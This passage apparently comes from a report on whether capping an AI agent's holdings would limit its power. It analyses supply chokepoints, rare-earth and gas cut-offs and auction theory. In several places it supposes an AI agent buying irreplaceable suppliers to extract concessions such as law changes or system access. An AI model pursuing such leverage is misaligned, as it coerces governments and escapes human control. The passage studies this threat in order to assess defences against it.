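The same reasoning applies to the sole supplier's part. Let x be the fraction of the normal supply that is left, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between the part and everything else that goes into the finished goods. If the supply of everything else stays the same, then as a fraction of its normal level

output = [0.01·x^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.99]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The 0.01 is the part's share of costs, and the 0.99 is the share of everything else. Baqaee and Farhi derive a formula of this form for a whole economy in which all inputs are equally hard to replace.

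Suppose the supplier cuts deliveries by 90%, so x is 0.1, and σ is 0.5. Both exponents are then −1, and output is 1 ÷ (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) = 1 ÷ 1.09, or 91.7% of normal, a fall of 8.3%. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1, output approaches x^0.01.

| Part of the supply lost | Fall in output, σ = 1 | Fall in output, σ = 0.5 | Fall in output, σ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
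| 10% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 68% |
| 99% | 4.5% | 50% | 97% |

When 10% of the supply disappears, the damage is close to the 0.1% that Hulten's theorem predicts, and σ hardly matters. Someone who had seen only small shortages could not tell a vital part from an ordinary one. σ matters much more when most of the supply disappears. For a part with normal sales of $1 billion a year, a year-long 90% cut would cost the customers $2.3 billion of output if σ is 1, $8.3 billion if it is 0.5 and $68 billion if it is 0.2.

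If customers bid against each other for the remaining tenth of the supply, spending on the part would rise from 1% of the value of output to 9% if σ is 0.5, or to 99% if σ is 0.2. Something similar but less extreme happened to oil.

Losing the part would do little harm if customers could replace it easily. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 2, even losing the entire supply would reduce output by only 2%.

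### Which elasticity is realistic?

Baqaee and Farhi reviewed industry-level estimates of the elasticity of substitution over one to a few years. They chose 0.9 for consumers switching between the products of different industries, 0.5 for producers switching between labor and purchased inputs, and 0.001 for producers switching between purchased inputs. At 0.001, a 90% cut in the part's supply would reduce output by almost 90%. So 0.2 is not an extreme assumption for a part that manufacturers need, at least in the short run.

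But these low numbers apply to switching between different kinds of input, such as steel and glass. Baqaee and Farhi point out that companies within an industry are usually good substitutes for one another. A glass factory with fifty competitors has very little power, even if no manufacturer can do without glass. The only maker of a part is more like an entire industry, because its customers can't buy that part from anyone else.

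Time also helps the customers. In a simple version of Baqaee and Farhi's model, when workers can move into the damaged industry and restore some of its production, the correction to Hulten's theorem falls by half if σ is 0.5 and by four fifths if σ is 0.2. The table assumes that workers cannot move and that customers have no stocks of the part, so it is a better guide to the first months of a long cut-off than to its third year.

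### What can a supplier demand?

A supplier that can do $68 billion of damage can't necessarily collect $68 billion, because customers will refuse any demand that costs them more than losing the part.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) bases its measure of power on a comparison of what a company earns with an input and what it would earn without it. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year with the input and would earn $70 million without it. It would accept a demand from the supplier that costs it up to $30 million a year, but no more. The supplier could demand a higher price, a political concession, or that the company stop buying from someone else.

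In their estimates, Clayton and colleagues express the gap as

power = log(profit with the input) − log(profit without it),

which makes it comparable between large and small targets. The profit without the input is what the target would earn after finding the best substitutes it can. The measure therefore covers the medium run, and the loss in the first weeks could be much larger.

The target can reduce the supplier's power by improving its own fallback, even if it never has to use it. The supplier can increase its power by making that fallback worse, for example by selling cheaply, because low prices discourage others from building an alternative.

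*A Framework for Geoeconomics*, the earlier paper by Clayton and colleagues, describes the inputs that make the best threats. Many customers use them, they add a lot of value, and they have poor substitutes. Some inputs, such as rare earths, oil and gas, have these properties for physical reasons. Others, such as the dollar payment system, become hard to replace because everyone else already uses them.

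### Why is 95% so much more than 85%?

Suppose a country imports an input from several others, and one supplier (or a group acting together) controls a fraction ω of those imports. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between different countries' versions of the same input, so it is above 1. If the supplier withdraws, the effective cost of the imported input is multiplied by

[1 ÷ (1 − ω)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)).

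The important quantity is 1 − ω, the share of the market that the supplier does not control. If the supplier's share falls from 95% to 85%, a drop of only about a tenth, the share the target can fall back on triples from 5% to 15%.

Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for goods and other services. Their formula then gives these results.

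| Supplier's share of imports | Cost multiplied by, financial services | Cost multiplied by, goods and other services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 11 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 367 | 2.5 |

The loss to the whole economy is much smaller than these numbers suggest, because a country can turn to its own banks and spends only a little of its money on financial services. Clayton and colleagues' full formula takes account of both. With their settings for financial services, it is approximately

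power = 36.4 × s × ln[1 − f + f ÷ (1 − ω)^0.141],

where s is the fraction of spending that goes on financial services and f is the fraction of those services that comes from abroad.

Suppose s is 5% and f is 30%. Losing access would then cut profits by 23% if the supplier controls 95% of the imports, by 15% if it controls 85%, and by 5% if it controls 50%. The supplier loses almost as much power when its share falls from 95% to 85% as when it falls from 85% to 50%. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues describe the same pattern, and give Russia as an example. Before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia had reduced the US-led coalition's share of its imported financial services from 94% to 84%, which they estimate roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia.

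The formula also quantifies the earlier case of two rival factories with one owner. If two rival suppliers each controlled 47.5% of the imports in this example, either could cut the country's profits by about 5% by withdrawing alone. An owner of both would control 95% of the imports and could cut profits by 23%. Under a market-value cap, the two suppliers together would count for twice as much as one, but owning both gives more than four times the power.

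### Does power follow size after all?

Economic size is a very good guide to the power of whole countries, even though the market price of a single asset can understate the power it gives.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulated what would happen if two countries stopped trading with each other. They used a 2022 table of the trade between 50 industries in 80 economies. There are 3,160 possible pairs of economies, and they ran the simulation for every one. Each simulation works like this:

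1. Trade between the two countries falls by 90% in both directions. The other 10% evades the ban.
2. Buyers look for the same type of input from their other suppliers, and sellers look to their other customers. Prices stay fixed, and 30% of the displaced trade finds no replacement.
3. Industries that are short of an input produce less. The elasticity of substitution between inputs is 0.5, as in the middle column of the earlier table of output losses.
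4. Their customers then run short too, and the losses spread through supply chains around the world until they settle.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil define the more powerful of two countries as the one that would lose a smaller percentage of its own economic activity if they stopped trading with each other. If Canada and the United States stopped trading, Canada would lose 9.3% and the United States 1.0%. In the median pair, one country's percentage loss is 4.4 times the other's. By this measure, the United States is more powerful than all 79 other economies, and China is more powerful than 78.

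The larger economy is more powerful in 94% of the pairs. To explain this, Bhattathiripad and Veetil split the result in two:

ratio of percentage losses = ratio of sizes × ratio of dollar losses.

A loss of $20 billion is 2% of a $1 trillion economy but 0.2% of a $10 trillion one. In the median pair of countries, one economy is about five times as large as the other, while their dollar losses differ by a factor of only about 1.3. The gap between their percentage losses therefore usually depends more on the sizes of their economies than on what they sell each other.

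The kind of trade matters more when two economies are similar in size. The smaller economy is more powerful in 23% of the 746 pairs in which neither is more than twice as large as the other. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but its factories need the fuel and ores it buys from Australia. Losing a dollar of these imports costs Korea about $4.60 of economic activity, while losing the sale costs Australia about $1.70. If they stopped trading, Korea would lose about 1.2% of its economic activity and Australia about 0.8%.

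These results do not depend much on the exact settings. When Bhattathiripad and Veetil varied the main settings, the same side remained stronger in at least 99% of the pairs.

### Who imposes sanctions on whom?

Bhattathiripad and Veetil also compared their measure with past sanctions. They reasoned that a country would seldom start a contest it expected to lose, so the countries that impose sanctions should usually be the more powerful side. They collected 45 decisions, made between 1998 and 2022, to restrict trade in goods, and calculated each side's power from the trade data of the time. They treated governments that acted together as one side.

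| Record | Cases | Sender more powerful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New sanctions | 36 | 32 |
| Retaliation | 9 | 3 |
| Global Sanctions Data Base | 185 | 170 |
| The same database without the United States and China | 109 | 94 |

Retaliation mostly comes from the weaker side, since a country usually retaliates against a stronger one that has already acted. In two of the four exceptions among new sanctions, the sides were almost equal. One of these was China's action against Japan in 2010, the year of their dispute over rare earths.

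This is decent evidence that power and size go together, but it does not show that the detailed model adds much, because a much simpler rule, that larger economies impose sanctions on smaller ones, would probably have done nearly as well. The test also covers only who imposed sanctions, not whether the target gave in. The most effective threats may be missing from the record because, as Clayton and colleagues point out, a supplier doesn't have to carry out a threat if the target complies.

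### Why single assets can be different

A cap on an agent's holdings applies to particular companies and factories, and the link between size and power is likely to be much weaker for them, for several reasons.

Fifty industries are too few to reveal most chokepoints. Bhattathiripad and Veetil treat everything within an industry as interchangeable, so in their model a buyer can replace a rare-earth magnet with any other product from the same industry. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their estimates, which may hide China's control of rare earths and other minerals. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization* (2025) uses the production of these magnets as its example of an industry that gives one country power over another, because a lot of high-value production in the United States depends on the magnets directly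 or indirectly.

A country's exports are also a mix of vital and ordinary products, and the ordinary ones lower the average loss per dollar of lost inputs. In Bhattathiripad and Veetil's simulations, each dollar of lost inputs reduces activity in the buyer's country by a median of $2.70. In the example of the 1% part, a 90% cut removes $900 million of parts, and each missing dollar reduces the customers' output by about $9 if σ is 0.5 and about $76 if it is 0.2.

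Percentage losses can also be misleading for a single owner. The sole supplier would lose 90% of its sales by making that cut, while its customers would lose at most 68% of theirs in the cases above. By Bhattathiripad and Veetil's measure, the supplier would be the weaker side. That makes some sense if the owner has only the factory, because they might have to give in before the customers do. But someone with $10 billion of other assets could hold out for years. So could an AI agent that had low running costs and cared more about the outcome than about the factory's profits. A market-value cap would help by limiting the other wealth an owner could fall back on, but it would not limit the damage.

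Researchers who study individual companies find a much looser connection between size and importance. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) used tax records to map which Hungarian companies supply which others. It then estimated how much of the network's output would be at risk if each company failed and nobody replaced it. Company-level figures such as size generally failed to explain the amount, which depended on the company's position in the network.

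*Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for the United States. If companies can partly replace their inputs, larger companies tend to be more important, though there are many exceptions. If companies can't replace their inputs at all, size and importance are almost unrelated, and some small companies put far more output at risk than their sales would suggest.

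Both studies simulate failures rather than observe them, so their results depend heavily on how replaceable they assume the inputs to be. When every company's inputs are treated as impossible to replace, the Hungarian study finds 66 companies that could each put about 42% of the network's output at risk, but it describes that case as unrealistic.

An agent that wanted leverage would look for the small companies that others can't replace, and a rule that works for 94% of country pairs offers little protection against a buyer searching for the exceptions. A cap on total holdings might limit the power of an agent that bought companies at random quite well, because most inputs have good substitutes and the agent would probably acquire few chokepoints.

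## What happened when suppliers cut off cheap but vital inputs?

The damage from a cut-off depends mostly on how quickly customers can replace the input, which nobody knows well until the supply stops. Since 2010, China has restricted exports of rare earths (a group of 17 chemically similar metals) and later of cheap car chips, and Russia has stopped most of its pipeline gas to Europe. In the first months, the threat or the damage was usually much larger than you would expect from the input's price. After a few years, most of that leverage had gone, with heavy rare earths as the main exception.

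### Rare earths in 2010

China mined 97% of the world's light rare earths in 2010, according to *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, an International Monetary Fund working paper (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues, 2026). The metals were cheap, and the world market was probably worth only $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

That July, China cut its export quota on rare earths for the year by about 40%. In September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coast guard ships near disputed islands, and traders reported that shipments of rare earths to Japan had stopped. China denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain after 17 days, but China was also applying other pressure, so it is hard to say how much the rare earths mattered. Shipments resumed in November.

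Rare earth prices kept rising, in some cases more than tenfold by mid-2011, but most factories kept running. Users found ways to need less. Japan's government worked with industry to reduce demand, and *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that the country's total demand fell 30% below its 2010 level. Prices took about two years to return to where they started, according to IEP@BU's *Why China also Depends on Western Economies for Rare Earths*. China dropped the restrictions after nearly five years, partly because it had lost a case at the World Trade Organization.

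China's leverage faded more in light rare earths than in heavy ones. By 2024 its share of light rare-earth mining had fallen to 58%. For the scarcer heavy rare earths, Bogmans and colleagues put its share at 98% of mining (counting ore from Myanmar) and 97% of separation, the difficult step that turns mixed ore into usable oxides. Low prices had also hurt rivals. Molycorp, which had reopened a large mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015.

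### The licenses of 2025

In April 2025, shortly after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, mostly heavy ones, and for magnets containing them. In 2024, world sales were about $6 billion for rare-earth oxides and about $25 billion for permanent magnets.

Exporters had to wait for licenses, although there was no formal ban. By May, China's magnet exports were about 70% lower than a year earlier, and shipments of even some magnets that the rules did not cover had stopped. Carmakers kept very small stocks, so Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week, and other carmakers in Europe and Asia cut production. Exports recovered within a few months.

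China got concessions in return. The Business Times' *Are China's rare earths really a potent weapon?* notes that China relaxed the restrictions after President Trump agreed to reduce tariffs and export controls. Some of these concessions only reversed measures the United States had taken during the dispute, such as a short-lived restriction on chip-design software. But in July the United States also let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 AI chip to China, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked that decision to magnets.

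On October 9, China announced much wider controls, which added five more elements and would have required licenses for foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After the two presidents met in South Korea, both sides backed down for a year, as Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) reports. The United States also suspended a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted company. China won this substantive concession with controls that had mostly not taken effect.

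### Supplies and talks in late 2026

China's pause on new rare earth controls was due to end in November 2026, but China extended it to January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. It also extended, to January 27, its suspension of a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The same week, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, and the two presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

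The April 2025 licensing rules have stayed in place (Mining Weekly, 2026). China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China supplied most countries freely while holding back shipments to the United States and, from January, to Japan. US imports of the controlled compounds and metals, excluding finished magnets, were 75% below their earlier level from November 2025 to September 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

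After China restricted exports of yttrium, a metal used in heat-resistant coatings for jet engines and protective coatings for chipmaking machines, its price abroad rose far above the Chinese price. In November 2026, a tonne of yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China. Before the controls, foreign prices for such metals were only slightly above Chinese ones, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *出口限制效應！大陸稀土境外價格狂飆 價差上看百倍*.

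*比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026) reports that China's shipments of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. The missing 869 tonnes were worth about $8 million at the Chinese price and would have been worth about $1 billion at the European price, though nobody could have bought or sold that much at that price.

The damage so far is much harder to find than the price rise. Two North American coating companies paused some production in February. One turned away small customers to keep its remaining stock for large ones, such as engine makers. In Japan, the chipmaker Kioxia and the engine-parts supplier IHI said in the autumn that their output had not suffered, though their stocks may eventually run out.

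Part of the price gap also comes from US policy. Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) reports that American buyers were paying more for heavy rare earths ahead of a Pentagon ban, due in January 2027, on magnets containing Chinese material. At the same time, oversupply was making light rare earths cheaper outside China.

### A chip that costs two cents

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips. It sells about 110 billion of them a year for roughly $2 billion, or just under two cents each. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought control of it in 2019 for around $3.6 billion.

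On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took the power to block major decisions at Nexperia because it feared the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court also suspended him. On October 4, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package about 70% of its chips.

Other companies make very similar parts, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it, which can take months. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada. It expected the shortage to reduce its annual profit by about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion), which is about half of Nexperia's annual sales.

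China began allowing chip exports for civilian use in early November, about five weeks after the ban, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19. China's victory was partial, because the court's suspension of the chief executive stayed in force. Chip supplies also did not return to normal. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory, and Honda had to stop plants in Japan and China for several days around the New Year.

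Nexperia is the closest of these cases to the imaginary sole supplier, since a private company, Wingtech, owned it and its price would fit under a cap of a few billion dollars. But two governments, rather than Wingtech, decided how to use the leverage, because each controlled one end of the production line. Wingtech lost control of the Dutch end while still owning the shares. Governments could do the same to an AI agent with a vital factory, if they acted before the agent got what it wanted.

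### Russian gas in 2022

Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, around 155 billion cubic meters. At the typical pre-crisis price of €20 per megawatt-hour, that much gas cost about €31 billion, or 0.2% of the EU's output.

After invading Ukraine, Russia demanded payment in roubles for its gas and cut off Poland, Bulgaria and Finland when their companies refused. It reduced flows to Germany through the Nord Stream pipeline from June and stopped them at the end of August. In September, explosions destroyed most of the pipeline. The European gas price briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour.

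Economists had spent the spring arguing about what a sudden stop would do to Germany, which got about 55% of its gas from Russia.

| Forecast from spring 2022 | Loss of German output |
| --- | --- |
| Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues | 0.5% to 3% |
| Bundesbank, Germany's central bank | Up to 5% |
| Joint forecast by leading research institutes | About 6.5% of a year's output, over two years |
| Tom Krebs, an economist at Mannheim | Up to 12% |

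Business leaders were gloomier still. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy.

The German economy grew by between 1% and 2% in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023. Gas use fell by about a fifth. Households turned down the heating, power stations burned other fuels, and chemical companies bought ammonia abroad instead of making it from gas. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by about a fifth, but the rest of German industry held up, so the losses did not spread down the supply chain in the way many people had feared they would.

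Germany was lucky that the complete stop came five months later than the forecasts assumed, which gave it time to fill its gas stores, and that the winter was mild. National output figures also leave out some of the cost. EU governments set aside roughly €650 billion to protect households and companies from high energy prices, although much of this was transfers rather than lost production. Even so, the forecasts of the smallest losses were the most accurate, and they came from a model like the one described earlier, in which a little substitution makes a large difference.

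Russia gained very little. Some companies accepted the new payment system, and Canada waived its sanctions to return a repaired pipeline turbine, which Russia then declined to take. Europe kept its sanctions and continued to arm Ukraine. By 2023, Russia supplied about 15% of the EU's gas imports, including liquefied gas, and the Russian gas company Gazprom made its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

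### What does the $6.5 trillion count?

The IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion a year of downstream production outside China would be at risk if China fully applied the rare-earth controls it announced in 2025. Cars make up over $3 trillion of that. The United States and Europe each account for more than $1.5 trillion.

The figure counts sales of products that need rare earths. A $40,000 car with $100 of magnets adds the full $40,000, including the value of its steel, glass and tires. The figure therefore measures how much production depends on rare earths. It would equal the loss from a cutoff only if production of all these goods stopped for a full year and the workers, factories and materials had no other use.

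The IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* refers to "up to" $6.5 trillion of activity that could be at risk, but the agency's longer summary less carefully calls the same number a potential economic cost. Others have also read it as a cost, including the analyst Joris Teer, who describes the European part in ChinaTalk's *Rare Earths* as $1.5 trillion "in terms of cost".

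Bogmans and colleagues show how much estimates of the losses depend on the method. They first use a similar measure, value added at risk, which excludes materials bought from other industries and counts only the part of each industry's production that uses rare earths. This was $155 billion for the United States in 2017. They then model an 80% cut in all rare-earth supplies, including magnets, and allow the losses to spread between industries.

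| Estimate for the United States | What it assumes | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEA | Counts all sales of exposed products | Over $1.5 trillion a year |
| Value added at risk | Exposed production stops, with no effect on other industries | $155 billion (0.8% of GDP) |
| Bogmans and colleagues, under a year | Almost no substitution for rare earths | 1.5% of GDP, or about $290 billion |
| Bogmans and colleagues, over five years | Much easier substitution | About 0.006% of GDP, or $1 billion |
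| Gros | Magnets without rare earths cost ten times more | $200 million |

The dollar amounts for Bogmans and colleagues are based on the size of the US economy in 2017, and the 0.006% is an average for six countries. They describe the 80% cut as a stress test, not a forecast.

The last estimate comes from Gros (2025), an economist who directs the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University and who called the cost a rounding error. His estimate looks too low. In Bogmans and colleagues' data, the three American industries that buy the most rare earths and magnets spent $274 million on them in 2017. If the price rose tenfold, those industries would pay about $2.5 billion more. That is only about 0.01% of GDP, so the correction does not support the alarming figures.

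The main disagreement is over how quickly buyers can find substitutes. Gros assumes that a buyer can get one by paying enough. That is reasonable over several years, but a carmaker with two weeks' supply of magnets cannot switch to a motor that nobody has designed yet. Bogmans and colleagues found that 97% of the gap between their high and low estimates is explained by the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs alone. They set it at 0.015 for the short run, which allows almost no substitution.

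### Who goes without?

Sceptics also argue that a shortage does not hit every user equally. The Business Times says alternative supplies can cover the highest-value uses even if they can't replace all of China's exports.

| Use | Tonnes | Output that depends on each tonne |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jet engines | 10 | $100 million |
| Car motors | 30 | $20 million |
| Headphones | 60 | $1 million |

The total output at risk is $1.66 billion. If the supply falls by 80% and every user loses the same proportion, the country loses $1.33 billion of output. If the remaining 20 tonnes go to whoever can pay most, the country still makes all the jet engines and a third of the car motors, and the loss is $460 million.

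This is a strong argument, and the coating company that kept its yttrium for engine makers supports it. But the argument depends on buyers deciding who goes without. A supplier that licenses each sale can make that decision itself. In this example, withholding only the 10 tonnes for jet engines would cost $1 billion, more than twice the damage of the 80% cut.

China's licenses do work somewhat like this. VOA reports that a ban on exports to US military users is still in force despite the truce. Restricted users can get around such targeting by buying resold goods, but according to 王, some Chinese suppliers with valid licenses are reluctant to ship because the goods might end up with a restricted user.

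### Does the weapon wear out?

*The rare-earth game*, a November 2026 essay in The Business Times by the director of the Bocconi institute, calls an embargo "a one-shot weapon with limited effects". China could hurt Western economies by cutting supplies, but users would redesign their products and find other sources, as they did after 2010. China therefore gains more from the threat if it rarely carries it out. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* makes a similar case.

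C3 Solutions' *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat* adds that China built the industry for economic reasons and gives up some of the benefits when it restricts sales. It also stresses that most of China's controls responded to trade restrictions by the United States and its allies. But the cost to China is easy to exaggerate. From January to October 2026, China exported 8.7% less rare-earth ore, metal and compounds than a year earlier but earned 46.4% more from them, according to the Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026).

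Even Gregory, a more worried analyst, expects the leverage to fade as other countries build their own supply chains. But he concludes that a supplier whose leverage will expire has a reason to use it soon. He notes that China threatened to restrict rare earths during the 2019–2020 trade war but never did, whereas in 2025 it restricted them twice.

How fast a supplier's leverage expires depends on the metal. The United States will rely on China for rare earths well into the 2030s, according to *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi* (Gleason, 2026). The IEA expects existing plants outside China and their planned expansions to meet about half of the demand outside China for mined rare earths in 2035, a quarter of the demand for refined rare earths and less than a fifth of the demand for magnets. Stockpiles would protect buyers sooner. The IEA estimates that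 holding a year's supply of exposed imports for every country outside China would have a net operating cost of only about $200 million.

The sceptics are right that a full embargo would destroy much of its own value. There is weaker evidence that this is true of the selective delays China has used since April 2025, which are mild enough for most customers to keep buying from China.

### How far did the price understate the leverage?

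Dividing the damage from a cutoff by the value of the missing input gives a rough measure of how far the input's price understates the supplier's power, although the damage is only an upper limit on what the supplier can demand.

The ten American industries that buy the most rare earths spent about $384 million on them and on magnets in 2017, so an 80% cut would remove about $307 million of inputs. In Bogmans and colleagues' model, each missing dollar of inputs reduces output by several hundred dollars in the first year, but by less than $4 after five years. Nobody has tried such a cut. The 2025 disruption was much shorter and did far less damage, yet it still brought concessions from the United States. In 2010 the price also understated China's leverage at first, but there is too little evidence of lost production to say by how much. By 2013 the gap between price and leverage had mostly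 closed for light rare earths, while heavy ones remained a chokepoint.

Honda's expected loss alone from the Nexperia chip shortage was more than a quarter of what Wingtech had paid for control of Nexperia. The ratio of that loss to the price of the missing chips must have been far higher. That ratio should fall, probably within a year or two, as carmakers approve other suppliers for parts that are easy to make.

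The gap between what the input cost and what its loss cost was small for Russian gas. Before the crisis, Germany spent about 1.2% of its national spending on gas imports, including about 0.7% on Russian gas. If the cut-off cost Germany 2% of a year's output, the loss was about three times its normal yearly spending on Russian gas. The 2% is a guess, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the cut-off. Russia had a huge share of a market with many other sellers, and within two years it had lost most of its leverage over most of Europe.

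The fading of this leverage helps customers, but it helps a market-value cap less than one might expect. Five weeks without two-cent chips were enough to get two governments to negotiate. An agent that wanted one permanent concession, such as a change in the law or access to a computer system, would need leverage only until the other side agreed.

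## Why does the price not rise to match the power?

If an asset gave its owner great power, buyers should bid up its price until it matched what the power was worth. Suppose a factory sells for $1 billion, but its owner could use it to gain $5 billion. The first buyer to notice might offer $1.2 billion and the next $2 billion, and the bidding should stop only near $5 billion. If markets always worked this way, a market-value cap would be enough on its own, because any asset powerful enough to worry about would be too expensive to fit under it.

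This objection is partly right, since prices can even rise above what an asset will earn. Asmussen (2015), in *Strategic Factor Markets, Scale-Free Resources, and Economic Performance*, cites a model by Chatain in which two similar rivals bid for a unique asset, and both offer more than it is worth in use because each wants to keep it from the other. Asmussen finds a similar effect for technologies and brands, which a seller can license to several firms at once.

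Suppose two similar firms each earn $100 million a year. If only one licenses a new technology, it will earn $130 million before paying for the license, and the other will fall to $85 million. If both license it, each will earn $112 million before paying. The seller can charge each firm $26 million, because at that price each does better by buying, whatever the other does. Both buy, and each ends up with $86 million. Each firm pays $26 million for a technology that adds only $12 million to its earnings, because it would be worse off if only its rival had it.

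Bidding usually raises a price only to what the second-highest bidder would pay. Buyers also count only the gains they know about, care about, and can safely keep. Each of these limits can leave the price far below what the power is worth.

### Who bids for the people who would be hurt?

Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, study sales in which the people who don't get the asset still care who does. In an ordinary auction, the most that such a person will pay is

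maximum bid = value of owning the asset + loss if the likely winner gets it instead.

A bidder's limit depends on who else might win. Suppose an asset is worth $10 million to any ordinary user. One buyer could make $15 million from it but would do $100 million of harm to others. Whether anyone stops this buyer depends on how many people share the harm.

| Victims sharing the $100 million loss | Most that each would bid | Likely winner |
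| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $110 million | The victim |
| 10 | $20 million | A victim, if one is willing to pay for all |
| 20 | $15 million | Too close to call |
| 100 | $11 million | The harmful buyer |

With 100 victims, the harmful buyer wins at a price of about $11 million. A victim can outbid the harmful buyer only if

total harm ÷ number of victims > harmful buyer's value − ordinary value.

The right-hand side is $5 million here, so there must be fewer than 20 victims. If the harm doubled to $200 million and the number of victims also doubled, the price would stay at $11 million.

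Even a few victims may fail to act, because each would rather let someone else pay. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, show this with a patent. To apply their formulas, suppose three firms sell the same product, two with costs of $20 a unit and one with costs of $40. The product's price starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every million units sold. The patent is useful only to the high-cost firm.

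| High-cost firm's new cost | Its gain in profit | Loss to each rival | Who buys the patent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $36 | $39 million | $49 million | A rival, to block it |
| $28 | $171 million | $141 million | The high-cost firm |

In the first case, either rival would pay $39 million to avoid losing $49 million, but each would prefer the other to do it. In the model, they never both turn up to bid. One stays away and leaves the other to pay for a patent it doesn't need. In the second case, the rivals stand to lose $282 million between them, much more than the high-cost firm would gain, but neither will pay more than $141 million. (Blocking the sale isn't always a good thing. Customers benefit when the high-cost firm becomes more efficient, and they don't bid either.)

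The victims could try to solve this by pooling their money, but competition law may forbid it if they are rivals, and Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that such deals are usually unstable even when they are legal. If the victims pay the seller to keep the asset, it would cost all the potential buyers less to agree among themselves not to buy it. But if nobody is paying the seller, the seller and one buyer can both gain by breaking that agreement. The exception is when one buyer values the asset so highly that the other bidders' values and losses make no difference.

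### A seller who charges everyone

A clever seller can earn much more than an ordinary auction would bring. In the example with 100 victims, the seller could sell the asset to one of them for nearly $11 million and charge each of the other 99 nearly $1 million for not selling it to the harmful buyer. The total is almost $110 million, as much as a single victim would have paid.

Each victim pays because the seller has promised to sell to the harmful buyer if that one victim refuses. The conditional bribes that made votes nearly free worked the same way, by giving each person a separate reason to comply. If every possible owner would do more harm than the asset is worth, the seller earns most by keeping it and collecting from everyone.

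Jehiel and colleagues think Ukraine's nuclear weapons fit this pattern. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil, and by one estimate a working arsenal would cost over $5 billion a year to maintain. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons but feared where they might end up. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $900 million, including $350 million to dismantle the weapons, and Russia was thought to have canceled about $900 million of debt. The money was only part of the deal, because Ukraine also wanted assurances about its security. Having just two main payers, each with a great deal to lose, made the deal easier.

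The scheme needs a seller who can make a believable threat to each victim and who knows how much harm each buyer would do. A harmful buyer has no reason to reveal that harm. Suppose there are three bidders, and the seller expects whichever one wins to cost each of the others $2 million. One bidder offers $10 million, the highest value the seller thought possible. The seller accepts, since $10 million is more than the $4 million of expected harm. If this buyer will actually cost the others $8 million each, the sale does $16 million of harm, but the price is no higher than a harmless buyer who expected the same profit would pay.

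There is still a good argument that the price should rise to match the power. If an owner can collect $110 million by threatening people, a buyer who only wants money should be willing to pay almost $110 million for the asset and then make the threats, so the price would rise even if the victims didn't bid.

### Threats are hard to turn into cash

Buyers don't pay for the chance to make threats partly because carrying them out is often illegal. Demanding payment in return for not causing harm may count as extortion. European competition law forbids dominant companies from charging unfair prices and, in some cases, from refusing to supply a customer. American law is more permissive of high prices if the company gained its monopoly lawfully, so a chokepoint there may sell for more.

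Governments also set some prices directly. A regulator usually limits what a town's water company can charge to its costs plus a modest return. Investors therefore value the company at roughly what its pipes and pumps are worth, however badly the town would suffer without water.

If the law permits a threat, the government can still take the asset away. Suppose a factory earns $100 million a year and is worth $1 billion. The owner could threaten to stop deliveries unless customers pay $3 billion. There is a 20% chance that they pay and the owner keeps the factory, and an 80% chance that the government seizes it without compensation. Making the threat is then worth

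0.2 × ($3 billion + $1 billion) = $0.8 billion,

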